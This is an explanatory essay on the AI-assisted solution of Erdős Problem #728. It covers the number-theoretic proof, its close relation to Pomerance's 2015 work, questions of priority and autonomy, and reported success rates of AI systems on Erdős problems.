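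Sothanaphan had more or less followed the practices that the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* called for five months later. A group of mathematicians published the declaration in June 2026, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. According to The Next Web, it asks mathematicians to disclose all their use of AI tools, take personal responsibility for the correctness of their results, and refuse to list AI systems as authors.

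Thousands of mathematicians signed the declaration, but Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* describes little consensus in the field about who deserves credit when a machine contributes to a discovery. Several mathematicians declined to sign because they thought an AI system that generates a valid proof should sometimes count as its author. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, an August 2026 reply to them, defends the declaration's position as a political statement. It argues that no universal definition of "author" settles the matter, and that mathematicians have to decide whom they want the word to cover.

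If AI systems can be authors, the best candidates are GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, for the Lean proof. ChatGPT has a weaker claim to authorship of most of the paper, where it translated an existing proof. Its claim to the appendix on sharper constants is stronger, because it helped Sothanaphan derive those results and then wrote the first draft. A person who had done that would normally expect to be a co-author.

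## How new is the result beside Carl Pomerance's earlier work?

Forum participants found no earlier solution of #728, but they did find a 2015 article that comes very close to one. In it, Carl Pomerance proved similar statements about (2m choose m) by comparing carries with spikes, as the AI systems later did.

### The literature searches

Someone searched the literature on #728 with ChatGPT on 15 December 2025, about three weeks before Barreto announced his first proof, and found nothing significant. KoishiChan searched again after the Lean proof of 6 January and found no earlier solution. The second search deserves more weight, because Sothanaphan writes that KoishiChan had been "highly successful" at finding old solutions to problems that an AI had apparently just solved. Sothanaphan adds that nobody can rule out an earlier solution.

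A search for #728 could easily miss the relevant work. The problem is about the factorials a! and b!, while number theorists who study this topic usually write about the "middle" or "central" binomial coefficient. Pomerance's article cites the 1975 paper where the question appeared, but it does so for a theorem about two odd primes and doesn't mention the question.

In January, Tao wrote that people had located "similar results proven by similar methods". In one of the further references he found, *Divisibility of the Central Binomial Coefficient (2n n)* (2019), Ford and Konyagin study how often m divides (2m choose m), a question Pomerance had left open. They prove that the share of such m tends to a positive limit slightly above 1/11. This doesn't help with #728, because the divisor there involves a long run of consecutive numbers rather than m alone.

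### What Pomerance had proved

Pomerance started from the old fact that m + 1 always divides (2m choose m). For example, when m = 5, (2m choose m) is 252, which is 6 times 42. He asked whether there is any other k for which m + k always divides (2m choose m).

The number m + k does not always divide (2m choose m). For example, it fails to when k = 2 and m = 2^j − 2, for any j ≥ 2. Then m + 2 = 2^j has j factors of 2, but m in binary is j − 1 ones followed by a zero, so adding m to itself produces only j − 1 carries and (2m choose m) has only j − 1 factors of 2. With j = 3, m is 6, and 8 doesn't divide (12 choose 6) = 924.

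Such exceptions are rare, though. Pomerance's main positive result is that for each fixed k ≥ 1, the number m + k divides (2m choose m) for a set of m of asymptotic density 1.

Pomerance's proof has much the same plan as the one the AI systems produced. Primes of at least 2k cause no trouble, for the same reason as in the later proof. For a smaller prime p, he considers all m up to some limit x. These have at most about D = log x / log p digits in base p, and he sets a threshold of D/(5 log D). If the digits behave as though they were random, hardly any m produces a number of carries at or below the threshold. Hardly any m + k has more factors of p than the threshold. For all other m, the carries outnumber the factors of p in m + k.

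He then remarked that the proof is easy to adapt to the whole product (m + 1)(m + 2)···(m + k) and left the details to the reader. He also noted that k may grow with x, as long as it doesn't grow too quickly.

### How far was this from #728?

Sothanaphan names two differences between Pomerance's theorem and the proof of #728. The AI systems' proof allows k to grow like log m instead of keeping it fixed, and its divisor is (m + k choose k) instead of the single number m + k.

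The difference in k is smaller than it sounds, because Pomerance had already remarked on letting k grow. Growth in k alone would not have answered the question. For the full product, k can't exceed a small multiple of log m for typical m, a limit published in 1968.

The change of divisor matters more, and it depends on Lemma 4, the cancellation by k!. The lemma means that (m + k choose k) always divides the least common multiple of m + 1, ..., m + k. For example, with m = 5 and k = 3, the least common multiple of 6, 7 and 8 is 168, which is three times (8 choose 3) = 56. This is a familiar kind of fact about binomial coefficients. If each of the numbers m + 1, ..., m + k separately divides (2m choose m), then so does their least common multiple, and therefore so does (m + k choose k).

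So #728 would follow from Pomerance's theorem about single factors, if the theorem held for all the factors up to k at once. The estimates he printed in 2015 are strong enough for this. They show that the number of m up to x for which m + i fails to divide (2m choose m) is at most

6i² · x^(1 − 1/(5 log 2i)) + 2i · x^(1 − 1/(5 + 5 log log x)).

Adding this up for every i from 1 to k gives at most

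6k³ · x^(1 − 1/(5 log 2k)) + 2k² · x^(1 − 1/(5 + 5 log log x)).

If k is C log x, then k³ and k² grow only as powers of log x. The two exponents reduce x by a factor of roughly exp(log x / (5 log log x)), which eventually exceeds any power of log x. So for every C, almost all m pass all the tests. For x = e^10,000 and k = 10,000, the sum gives fewer than one exception per 10⁷⁰ values of m.

The 2015 article therefore contained all the difficult estimates for #728. It lacked only the fact about least common multiples and one more sum, which nobody had reason to write down without the right question in mind.

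### A statement on the same page as the question

The authors of the question had also come close to the answer. In their 1975 paper, Erdős and colleagues write A(n) for the smallest whole number that doesn't divide (2n choose n). A few lines after the question that became #728, they state without proof that for any ε > 0 and almost all n,

exp((log n)^(1/2 − ε)) < A(n) < exp((log n)^(1/2 + ε)).

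The lower limit is enough to prove Theorem 1. Set y = exp((log m)^0.4), so that for almost all m every number up to y divides (2m choose m). Let k be C log m, for any C. For almost all m, no power of a prime p ≤ 2k that exceeds k³ divides any of m + 1, ..., m + k, because such divisors are too rare. For large m, k³ is far smaller than y, so any power of a prime p ≤ 2k that divides one of these numbers is below y and therefore divides (2m choose m). Primes above 2k need no argument, and Lemma 4 completes the proof.

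The authors evidently didn't combine the two remarks, or they wouldn't have left the question open. The question was only one of their closing remarks, and they may have given it very little thought.

### Pomerance's reply and his note

Pomerance told the forum on 11 January, five days after Aristotle finished the proof, that his method should extend to a similar result with one more lemma, which is the same as Lemma 4. Sothanaphan doesn't say whether Pomerance thought of the lemma independently or had seen it in the AI systems' proof.

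He then wrote up the result in a note. The table compares the note's two theorems with the corresponding results in Sothanaphan's paper. Each holds for a set of m with asymptotic density 1.

| Divides (2m choose m) | Pomerance's note | Sothanaphan's appendices |
|---|---|---|
| (m + k choose k) | All k up to exp(0.8 √(log m)) | All k up to exp(c √(log m)), for any c below √(log 2) ≈ 0.833 |
| (m + 1)(m + 2)···(m + k) | All k up to η log m, for any η below 1/log 4 ≈ 0.721 | All k up to c log m, for any c below 1/(2 log 2) ≈ 0.721 |

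The two constants in the last row are equal, since log 4 = 2 log 2. Pomerance remarks that any constant below √(log 2) would work in place of 0.8 in the first row, so the results agree there too.

Sothanaphan and Pomerance did not reach this agreement independently. Sothanaphan added the sharper constants after seeing a version of Pomerance's note, and he points out that they match it. Pomerance thanks Alexeev, Sothanaphan and Tao, among others, for comments and for pointing out errors, and invites readers to compare his note with Sothanaphan's paper. The note is good evidence that the 2015 method is sufficient, but weaker evidence about how easily someone would have found the proof unprompted, because Pomerance knew which theorem to aim for and that it was true.

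The paper cites Pomerance's note as a preprint, and he dated one version 27 January 2026. The journal *Integers* has since published the note as article A47, according to its contents page, *Volume 26 (2026)*.

### Where the square root comes from

Problem #728 requires only gaps of a few, or a few thousand, times log n. Both authors reach much larger gaps, of exp(c √(log n)). When log n is 10,000 and c is 0.8, this is e^80, or about 5.5 × 10³⁴.

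The square root is the result of a trade-off in the counting. A number m near M has about log M / log p digits in base p. It produces no carries at all if every digit falls in the lower half, which has a probability of about

2^(−log M / log p).

This probability is largest for the largest primes, because numbers have the fewest digits in those bases. The proof has to deal with the primes up to 2k, so the worst case is about 2^(−log M / log k). There are fewer than 2k such primes. Adding up the probabilities gives, roughly, at most

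k · 2^(−log M / log k).

Raising k makes this larger in two ways, since there are more bases to worry about and fewer digits in the worst of them. The total stays small only if log k is less than log 2 · log M / log k. Multiplying both sides by log k gives

(log k)² < log 2 · log M,

so k has to be below exp(√(log 2) · √(log M)).

In the example with M near e^10,000 and k near 5 × 10³⁴, the largest relevant primes are around 10³⁵, and M has about 124 digits in a base that size. The chance that 124 random digits all fall in the lower half is about 1 in 2 × 10³⁷. Even with 10³⁵ bases, the chance of this happening in at least one of them would be less than 1%.

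The AI systems' original estimates are cruder than this. They require half the expected number of large digits, although a few carries would be enough, and they use a weak bound on how often m falls short. With the figures in the paper's main proof, c would have to be below about 0.19. Pomerance's printed estimates from 2015, added up as above, would allow c up to about 0.25.

### Theorem 2 and two more Erdős problems

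AI systems solved two neighbouring problems within days, #729 on 10 January and #401 on 11 January. To treat them together with #728, Sothanaphan extracted a more general statement from the proof, Theorem 2. It says that there are positive constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for almost all m and every k up to exp(c₁ √(log m)),

- for each prime p ≤ 2k, (2m choose m) has at least c₂ log m / log p more factors of p than (m + k choose k)
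- for each larger prime, it has at least as many.

Theorem 1 requires only that there be enough factors. Theorem 2 shows a large surplus of them at every small prime, and the other two problems use up that surplus.

Problem #729 leaves out k! and instead allows the denominator of n!/(a! b!) to contain primes below some limit that depends on C. For the usual triples, n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k,

n!/(a! b!) = (2m choose m) / ((m + k choose k) · k!).

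The surplus now has to pay for the factors of p in k!, of which there are at most k/(p − 1). If k is c log m, this works whenever

(p − 1)/log p ≥ c/c₂.

The left side grows with p, so the condition holds for all primes above a threshold that depends on c but not on m. For example, the sharper version of the theorem allows c₂ = 0.4, so with c = 10 the left side must be at least 25. It is 23.7 for p = 113 and 26.0 for the next prime, 127. So for almost all m, the denominator has no prime factor above 113, even though the gap is about 10 log n.

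In #401, Erdős and Graham asked for more precise control of the small primes. They multiplied n! by the nth power of each of the first r primes, and asked whether a! b! can divide the result with a + b greater than n + f(r) log n, for some function f that grows without limit. The same triples work because the extra powers provide n = 2m additional factors of each small prime, while the shortfall is never more than k, a multiple of log m.

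The copy of Bloom's page for #729 on Open-access mathematical research insights credits Barreto and the forum participant Leeham, who used ChatGPT and Aristotle to modify the argument for #728. But Sothanaphan's history gives the impression that people noticed the connection only afterwards. If the systems did start from the proof of #728, #729 is more an extension of that success than a separate one. Either way, the short derivations from Theorem 2 suggest that the three problems together involve about as much mathematics as one.

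### Why the product stops at 0.72 log m

For n!/(a! b!) to be a whole number, the surplus has to cover k! at every prime, including 2. This is again the case of Pomerance's product (m + 1)···(m + k), and it explains the constant 0.721.

The table shows what each small base must contribute when k is 0.721 log m. The last two columns give, for a typical m, the share of digits that are large and the share of places that produce a carry.

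| Base p | Share of places that must carry | Large digits | Actual carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The constant can't be larger because there is no slack in base 2, as the earlier count of factors of 2 showed. A typical m near e^10,000 has about 7,213 ones among its 14,427 binary digits, so it fails once k is much above 7,213. Even an m whose binary digits were all ones would fail once k passed about 14,427, or 1.44 log m.

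Counting large digits misses too many carries in base 3, so there Pomerance takes the digits in blocks of three and averages the carries inside a block. That gives 34 carries for every 81 digits, or about 0.42 per digit, just above the 0.40 he needs.

The "one key new idea" in Sothanaphan's last appendix is to follow the carries along the whole number. In base 3, a place produces a carry with probability 2/3 if it receives one and 1/3 if it doesn't, so over a long number about half of the places carry. This method is tidier than Pomerance's blocks, but both give the same constant.

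The limit of 1.44 log m applies more widely. Li (2026), in *Prime-Power Rarefaction and a Density-One Lower Bound for Erdős Problem 400*, proves that for any a and b, if a! b! divides n!, then a + b exceeds n by at most about 1.44 log n, plus a much smaller term. Counting factors of 2 had given only a bound of 2.89 log n, twice as large. Li also shows that for almost all n, some a and b achieve a gap of 1.2 log n. The factor k! is therefore needed once C exceeds about 1.44, and the older results about a! b! dividing n! cannot prove Theorem 1 for any such C.

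### Is √(log 2) the best constant?

Sothanaphan has only a heuristic argument that the other constant, √(log 2), is the best possible. If k may go up to exp(c √(log m)) with c above √(log 2), then m should have no carries in some prime base p of about that size, and such a prime can make the divisibility fail. The expected number of these primes grows without limit, but they could be concentrated on a few values of m, so a typical m might have none. Pomerance likewise wrote that he knew of no improvement beyond √(log 2), and could rule out only much faster growth, with k as large as a fixed power of m.

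A June 2026 theorem that Li proved for a different problem, #731, appears to close this gap. Li shows that for almost all m, the smallest number that doesn't divide (2m choose m) is exp(√(log 2 · log m)), up to a factor that is negligible on this scale.

This smallest non-divisor, q, is always a prime power p^a. If m + k is the next multiple of q after m, then adding k to m in base p produces a carry in each of the last a digits, unless p divides m, which happens too rarely to matter. By Kummer's theorem, q then divides (m + k choose k), so (m + k choose k) can't divide (2m choose m).

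For m = 10, the smallest number that doesn't divide (20 choose 10) = 184,756 is 3. The next multiple of 3 after 10 is 12, so k = 2. Then (12 choose 2) = 66 is a multiple of 3, so it doesn't divide 184,756.

Since k is at most q, for almost all m the divisibility fails for some k just above exp(√(log 2) · √(log m)). The constant in both authors' theorems would then be exact for typical m. But #728 asks only for infinitely many examples, and rare m may have much larger gaps.

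### What was new?

After these discoveries, Tao added a note to his January posts on 5 March 2026. He wrote that the methods in the AI results were very similar to those in Pomerance's "2014 paper", and that Pomerance's new note showed how those methods solve #728. (The article appeared in 2015, but Pomerance's preprint is dated July 2014.) Tao still considered the AI solution the first to address this problem explicitly, and repeated that the flawed wording was part of the reason.

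Theorem 1 is new in the sense that nobody is known to have stated or proved it before January 2026, but the method is old. Deriving the theorem from Pomerance's published estimates takes a paragraph, so it might well be called a nice corollary of his work.

A more sceptical but plausible reading is that GPT-5.2 Pro recombined work from its training data. The 1975 paper and Pomerance's preprint are both freely available online, and training data that covers a large share of the web probably includes one or both. The course of the two rounds also fits this reading. The model's first argument apparently ignored k!, so it presumably tried to make the whole product (m + 1)···(m + k) divide (2m choose m). Pomerance left that statement to his readers, and it would be a natural starting point for a model trained on his article.

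But the finished proof differs from Pomerance's. It requires half the expected number of large digits, where he uses the threshold D/(5 log D), and it bounds the failures differently. Someone reinventing the argument from Kummer's theorem would also begin with carries and then worry about unusually high prime powers, because there are few other ways to begin. We can't tell from the finished Lean file whether the model remembered the argument or reinvented it, especially after Aristotle had worked on the file twice. The model's conversation with Barreto might contain some clues.

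A result that recombines earlier work can also be new. Pomerance's own note combines his 2015 argument with one extra lemma, and *Integers* published it. The AI systems added the same lemma, in the right place, and a complete proof that a computer could check.

The problem stayed open mainly because it lacked a sound statement. Number theorists had little reason to spend time on it while its wording allowed easy answers. Once the forum had fixed the intended version, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle solved it within about a day, and Pomerance saw his own way to solve it within a week. This suggests the question was easy for anyone with the right background who happened to ask it. The AI systems solved it first partly because Barreto was working through the list of problems and specialists were not.

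No earlier solution seems to have surfaced since. In June 2026, Li reviewed the related literature for Problem #400 and cited both Pomerance's note and Sothanaphan's paper for the range up to 0.72 log m. In a paper on #731, Li reviews several decades of work on the prime factors of binomial coefficients and credits the range up to exp(0.8 √(log m)) to Pomerance's 2026 note rather than to anything older.

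## Was this the first Erdős problem solved by AI alone, and how typical was it?

Nobody has found a human solution of #728 from before January 2026. The paper's abstract also implies that no AI system had fully and autonomously solved any other Erdős problem by then. Whether that is true depends on several problems that people had credited to AI in the preceding weeks, and on how strictly one reads "fully" and "autonomously".

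### The earlier candidates

| Problem | What happened | Why it wasn't the first |
|---|---|---|
| #124 | AI produced a solution in November 2025 | It solved only a misstated form of the question |
| #333 | Barreto posted a proof by GPT-5.2 Pro on 25 December 2025 | Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper |
| #897 | AI produced a solution | The literature already contained essentially the same one |
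| #1026 | AI helped to produce a solution | There was an earlier human solution |
| #848 | People and AI solved it together | The solution wasn't autonomous |

As with #124, the AI systems in the first round of #728 proved something other than the intended statement. But Barreto had a proof of the intended version of #728 two days later.

According to Quanta Magazine, Barreto announced the #333 solution as "the first case of an LLM fully autonomously resolving an Erdős problem", as far as he and Price knew. Sothanaphan later used almost the same words for #728. When the 1977 paper turned up, Barreto wrote that he had "fallen for this twice" and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully. So #728 was at least the third time he believed he had a new solution, which helps explain why the forum wanted a literature search before accepting it.

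### A solution from December 2025

Google DeepMind had a stronger candidate but didn't publish it until the end of January. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe a run of Aletheia, a mathematics research agent built on Gemini Deep Think. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, they gave it all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. They credit it with complete and apparently new solutions to two of them, #652 and #1051.

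The solution to #652 follows immediately from results already in the literature. For #1051, mathematicians had published work on closely related questions without settling the problem itself. Feng and colleagues don't think any earlier human argument directly inspired Aletheia's solution to #1051, though it uses a classical technique. People and AI systems later generalized that solution in a separate paper.

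The AI solution to #1051 was written about four weeks before the one to #728, but #728 was publicly recognized first because Feng and colleagues held back their results while they checked them. Their paper is dated 29 January, two days after the latest dated version of Sothanaphan's, so he could hardly have taken account of #1051. His wording, "the first Erdős problem regarded as" solved in this way, is still defensible, but a headline calling #728 the first Erdős problem solved by AI would probably be wrong.

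Mathematicians usually give priority to whoever publishes first. For another problem, #397, Aletheia found a counterexample in December, and GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle later found the same one independently. Feng and colleagues on the DeepMind team wrote that they could prove their date from internal logs but were content to give up priority. The problem soon turned out to be a variant of one from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, so neither solution was new.

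Barreto is one of the 24 authors of the DeepMind paper, which lists #728 among the problems AI had resolved autonomously.

### Could an older solution of #728 still turn up?

AI solutions to Erdős problems have often turned out not to be new. Feng and colleagues had 13 correct answers to the intended questions, but the literature already contained solutions to eight of them. They once counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to five as they and outside experts found older work. Quanta Magazine gives the number as four, so it may have fallen again.

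Old solutions can be very hard to find. For example, an offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers Problem #1089, but its authors seem not to have known they had solved an Erdős problem. A search for the problem's name or usual wording would miss a remark like that.

Feng and colleagues find it "highly plausible" that people had already discovered all the AI solutions with no known source, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems, and hadn't thought them worth publishing. Nobody can test this directly. It seems less likely for #728 than for most, because people would have had to ask the right version of the question first.

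Pomerance's reply to the forum is some further evidence that there was no older solution, since he knows the literature on divisors of (2m choose m) as well as anyone and would presumably have mentioned any he knew of.

### What "fully" means here

"Fully" distinguishes the proof of 6 January from the partial result two days earlier. The AI systems answered the whole question, as the forum had reconstructed it, for every pair of constants C₁ and C₂. Tao made this qualification in his first post, calling the problem solved "in the spirit of the problem" as reconstructed by the website's community.

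Many AI solutions fail because they solve the wrong version of the problem. In the DeepMind run, 63 of Aletheia's answers were technically correct, but 50 of those addressed a reading that Erdős can't have intended, often trivially. Sometimes the listed statement contained a mistake. More often, Aletheia misinterpreted an ambiguous term because it hadn't been given the conventions that Bloom explains on his site.

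Problem #728 was presumably among the 700, since it was still unsolved in December, but it isn't among the 13 successes. Feng and colleagues don't say whether Aletheia found nothing or found one of the easy solutions that the original wording allowed.

They do describe a similar case, Problem #75. Aletheia found a nontrivial solution to the problem as listed, and Bloom's site had copied the statement accurately from one of Erdős's papers. But the experts the team consulted realized that Erdős himself had written it down wrongly, so the solution didn't count. For #728, people noticed the flawed wording while Barreto was still working on the problem, so he could ask for a proof of the better version.

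Google DeepMind's next large project shows how much can hide behind the word "solved". In May 2026 the company announced that an agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom went through the nine and found that they were formal statements belonging to only seven problems:

- The agent had unambiguously resolved four problems: #26, #125, #152 and #846.
- For #741, the answer depended on which definition of "density" one used, and one version remained open.
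- It had settled two of the three parts of #12.
- For #138, it had resolved only a variant, though one that Erdős had also posed.

By comparison, #728 has a good claim to be fully solved. The remaining doubt is about what Erdős and his colleagues meant in 1975, which a proof cannot settle.

### How autonomous was it?

Sothanaphan counts a solution as autonomous if no human supplied a mathematical idea. The claim that the #728 solution meets this test relies on Barreto's word and Tao's support, because the paper doesn't include the prompts.

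Tao's phrase "more or less autonomously" allows for the feedback between the two rounds. Most of that feedback specified which question GPT-5.2 Pro should answer. If Bloom's site had listed the large-C version from the start, Barreto could have put it in his first prompt and might not have needed a second request, though we can't know whether the model would have found the right argument straight away. The feedback also indicated that a stronger result was worth trying for, which a system working alone would have had to decide for itself.

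Feng and colleagues call the DeepMind project "semi-autonomous" in their title, but they call some of its solutions autonomous. People sorted through the answers, discarded the wrong ones and searched the literature, but they didn't change the core of the mathematics. Under this usage, #728 is an autonomous solution from a semi-autonomous project, and the word "autonomous" allows for a good deal of human work around the solution.

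Other writers measure autonomy by how much of the research process an AI system runs. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to research with AI, has a scale whose highest level is Level 4. At that level, a researcher brings an idea, or just a well-posed question, and outlines a plan. An agent then works for hours or days, testing approaches, recording results and revising its plan.

The work on #728 doesn't fit neatly on this scale. Barreto seems to have given GPT-5.2 Pro less mathematical guidance than a Level 4 researcher might, since the scale allows that guidance to include partial results and promising directions. But he did more of the routine work himself, such as moving the argument from one company's system to another's and deciding when to ask again. A short program could have moved the argument, but deciding to ask again required someone who had followed the forum's discussion.

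The FrontierMath Erdős benchmark is stricter. It gives each AI model a formal statement, a fixed budget and one attempt, and allows no guidance. The work on #728 would have broken these rules because it took more than one request. However, people prepare the formal statements in advance, so the models never have to work out what Erdős meant, which was the hard part of #728 for the people involved.

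*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* includes an even stricter notion of autonomous discovery, in which an AI system must make discoveries that it finds interesting and important itself. According to the paper, which appeared in April 2026, three months after the solution of #728, there was still no generally accepted case of an AI making a mathematical discovery on its own, except in narrow fields where a computer can search a fixed set of possibilities. For #728, Erdős and his colleagues chose the question and Barreto chose to try it, so the AI systems only had to find a proof.

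According to the same paper, notions of autonomy differ in how much existing mathematics a system starts with. At one extreme, an imagined "MathZero" would receive only the foundations and have to rediscover everything else. A more practical experiment, suggested in a footnote, is to train a language model only on mathematics written before a certain date and compare its discoveries with what people found later.

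For #728, a useful training cut-off would be June 2014, just before Pomerance posted his preprint. If a model trained only on earlier texts could still find the proof, Pomerance's article wasn't necessary. Nobody seems to have tried this. When Aletheia's solutions matched older ones, Feng and colleagues scanned the record of its reasoning to check that it hadn't simply copied them. They still couldn't rule out what they call "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without identifying the source.

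### How Tao's wiki sorts the cases

Tao's wiki separates problems that AI tackled by itself from collaborations between people and AI, and has further categories for formalization and literature searches. A single list of "problems solved by AI" would mix these different kinds of help.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts the wiki's entries up to 30 June 2026, half a year after #728. Solutions like it, by AI working alone, still had fewer entries than each of the categories for collaboration, formalization and literature search. The literature-search category had 84 entries about 77 different problems.

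The wiki lists what people have reported and has no fixed list of attempts, so its counts can't give a success rate. A problem can also have several entries, so adding up the categories might count it more than once. Problem #728 might be counted three times, because AI produced the argument, wrote the formal proof and searched the literature in December.

A problem's category can also change. At the end of January, Feng and colleagues listed eight problems that AI had fully and autonomously resolved: #205, #281, #401, #543, #652, #728, #729 and #1051. Yet elsewhere in the same paper, they mention that someone had found an older solution to #281 after the announcement. They describe their classification as an upper limit on how much is new.

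Pomerance's 2026 note doesn't change which of their categories #728 belongs to, because an "independent rediscovery" requires a solution that was already in the literature, and his 2015 article stopped short of one. But three of the eight problems, #401, #728 and #729, depend on closely related arguments, so the list contains fewer than eight separate achievements.

### How often does AI succeed?

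Three projects have reported how many problems their AI systems attempted.

| Project | What AI attempted | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, December 2025 | 700 problems listed as open | 13, including 8 with older solutions | 1.9% |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 formal statements | 9 | 2.5% |
| Adamczewski and Bloom, September 2026 | 68 formal statements chosen for interest and difficulty | 2, by the best of five models | 3% |

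The shares are similar, but they measure different things. The 13 successes in the first row include five problems for which Aletheia only found an existing solution in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a rate of successful proof, both for this reason and because nobody had independently checked that all 700 problems were open. Five of the 13 solutions were new, and three of those settled only part of a problem. That leaves two complete new solutions from 700 problems, or about 0.3%.

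The same run also gives a success rate of 6.5% if we count only the answers that passed Aletheia's own checker and that people could clearly judge. The checker rejected most answers, leaving 212 that might be correct. People couldn't give a clear verdict on 12 of these. Of the other 200, 137 had fundamental errors, and the rest were the 50 that answered the wrong question and the 13 successes.

A Lean check would have caught the 137 faulty proofs, if someone could have formalized the problems. It wouldn't have caught the 50 technically correct answers that addressed the wrong question, about four fifths of the technically correct total. For #728, Aristotle dealt with faulty proofs and the forum dealt with answers to the wrong question.

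Another estimate, from Ivanisvili and Seven's database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, is a success rate of 1 to 2%.

The agent in the second row worked in Lean from the start, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. According to *Eureka* (2026), a simpler loop, in which a model writes a proof and Lean checks it, solved the same nine problems, though it cost more on the hardest ones. Barreto did something similar manually, using GPT-5.2 Pro to supply the idea before Aristotle began its own search.

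The test in the third row was the most carefully controlled. Bloom chose problems whose solutions would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found them. Each model had $300 and 72 hours per problem, with no internet access but an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved #74 for $218 and #126 for $247. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

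GPT-5.2 Pro wasn't in the comparison, but two later models from the same company scored zero, so the problems in the benchmark are probably much harder than #728. Bloom has criticized the use of his whole list as a benchmark because many of the problems that AI solved were obscure and needed only a straightforward modification of well-known techniques, a description that also fits #728.

Adamczewski and Bloom also made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets. It solved #74 in all six attempts, #126 in all four, and three more problems in only some attempts. They completed another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems, and none succeeded. A model can solve some problems but not most, so a 3% success rate doesn't mean that 30 or 40 attempts will solve any given problem.

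Nobody has reported running GPT-5.2 Pro on #728 repeatedly from a fresh start, so the model might solve it every time, or Barreto might have been lucky.

### Failures that nobody reports

A single success is weak evidence of a model's ability unless we know how many problems it failed to solve, and there is no such count for Barreto and Price's batches. Suppose a model can solve 1% of the open problems on Bloom's site. Someone who tries 100 random problems has a 63% chance of at least one success, which rises to 95% with 300 problems. An announcement of the one solved problem would look the same if the model could solve half of them.

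Adamczewski and Bloom report that Tao raised this in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, where he said, "Successes are announced and failures are not." He also complained that people who announce solutions often don't disclose the cost, that it is unclear how far human experts guided the AI, and that much of a solution may already have been in the literature. The evidence for #728 has all of these weaknesses to some degree. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody compares different models on the same problems. That comparison is missing for #728 too.

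None of this casts doubt on the proof. It limits what one can infer from #728 about GPT-5.2 Pro's ability in general.

Large companies have had the same problem. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems, each costing less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives this lack of rigour as a reason for the benchmark, because Erdős problems had become a central but informal measure of AI's mathematical ability.

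Failures also take up people's time. Feng and colleagues argue that people who claim AI is "accelerating science" usually count the hours it saves when it succeeds, but not the hours people spend checking wrong answers, finding subtle mistakes and searching for older solutions. In their project, searching the literature and working out what Erdős had meant took longer than checking the mathematics. For #728, volunteers on the forum did that work.

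### Easy problems came first

In most respects #728 was typical of what AI could do with Erdős problems that winter. It is a number theory problem, and Quanta Magazine lists number theory, combinatorics and graph theory as the fields most accessible to language models. The people behind it were also typical. Bloom was surprised that most of the new results up to the spring came from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models, while large companies had stronger unreleased ones.

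The argument for #728 was typical too. Barreto stresses in the DeepMind paper that the solutions to #205, #401, #728 and #729 closely follow earlier human arguments. Feng and colleagues thought that the right expert could easily have solved any of the open questions their project answered, and that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

Later in January 2026, Tao described a trade-off between how much of a solution AI had produced and how difficult or new that solution was. He arranged the examples along a spectrum:

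1. AI alone had found short solutions that mostly followed a standard technique, often with a very similar result already in the literature.
2. AI had modified existing solutions, for instance by turning a partial solution into a full one.
3. People and AI had worked together on moderately complicated and new solutions, with AI supplying important calculations or steps.
4. People had written difficult research papers mostly by traditional means, and used AI for code, references or pictures.

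The finished proof of #728 belongs at the first point on the spectrum, though the way Barreto obtained it also resembles the second, since GPT-5.2 Pro upgraded its own partial solution. In either case, #728 is at the end of the spectrum where AI did the most and the mathematics was easiest.

The trade-off held for only a few months. In the spring, GPT-5.4 Pro solved #1196, which mathematicians had worked on for 60 years. According to Physics World, earlier AI solutions had used standard techniques, while this one took an entirely different approach from the one people had followed. Tao told Scientific American that people who looked at the problem had collectively "made a slight wrong turn at move one". In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, one of his best-known, with tools from a distant branch of mathematics. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers wrote that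 if a person had written the paper, he would have recommended it to a leading journal without hesitation. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported that month. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each; the number of problems tried is missing for #728. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's page for the benchmark, 17 of the 68 problems that Bloom had picked out in August as the most difficult and interesting had solutions, many of them from OpenAI's October release.
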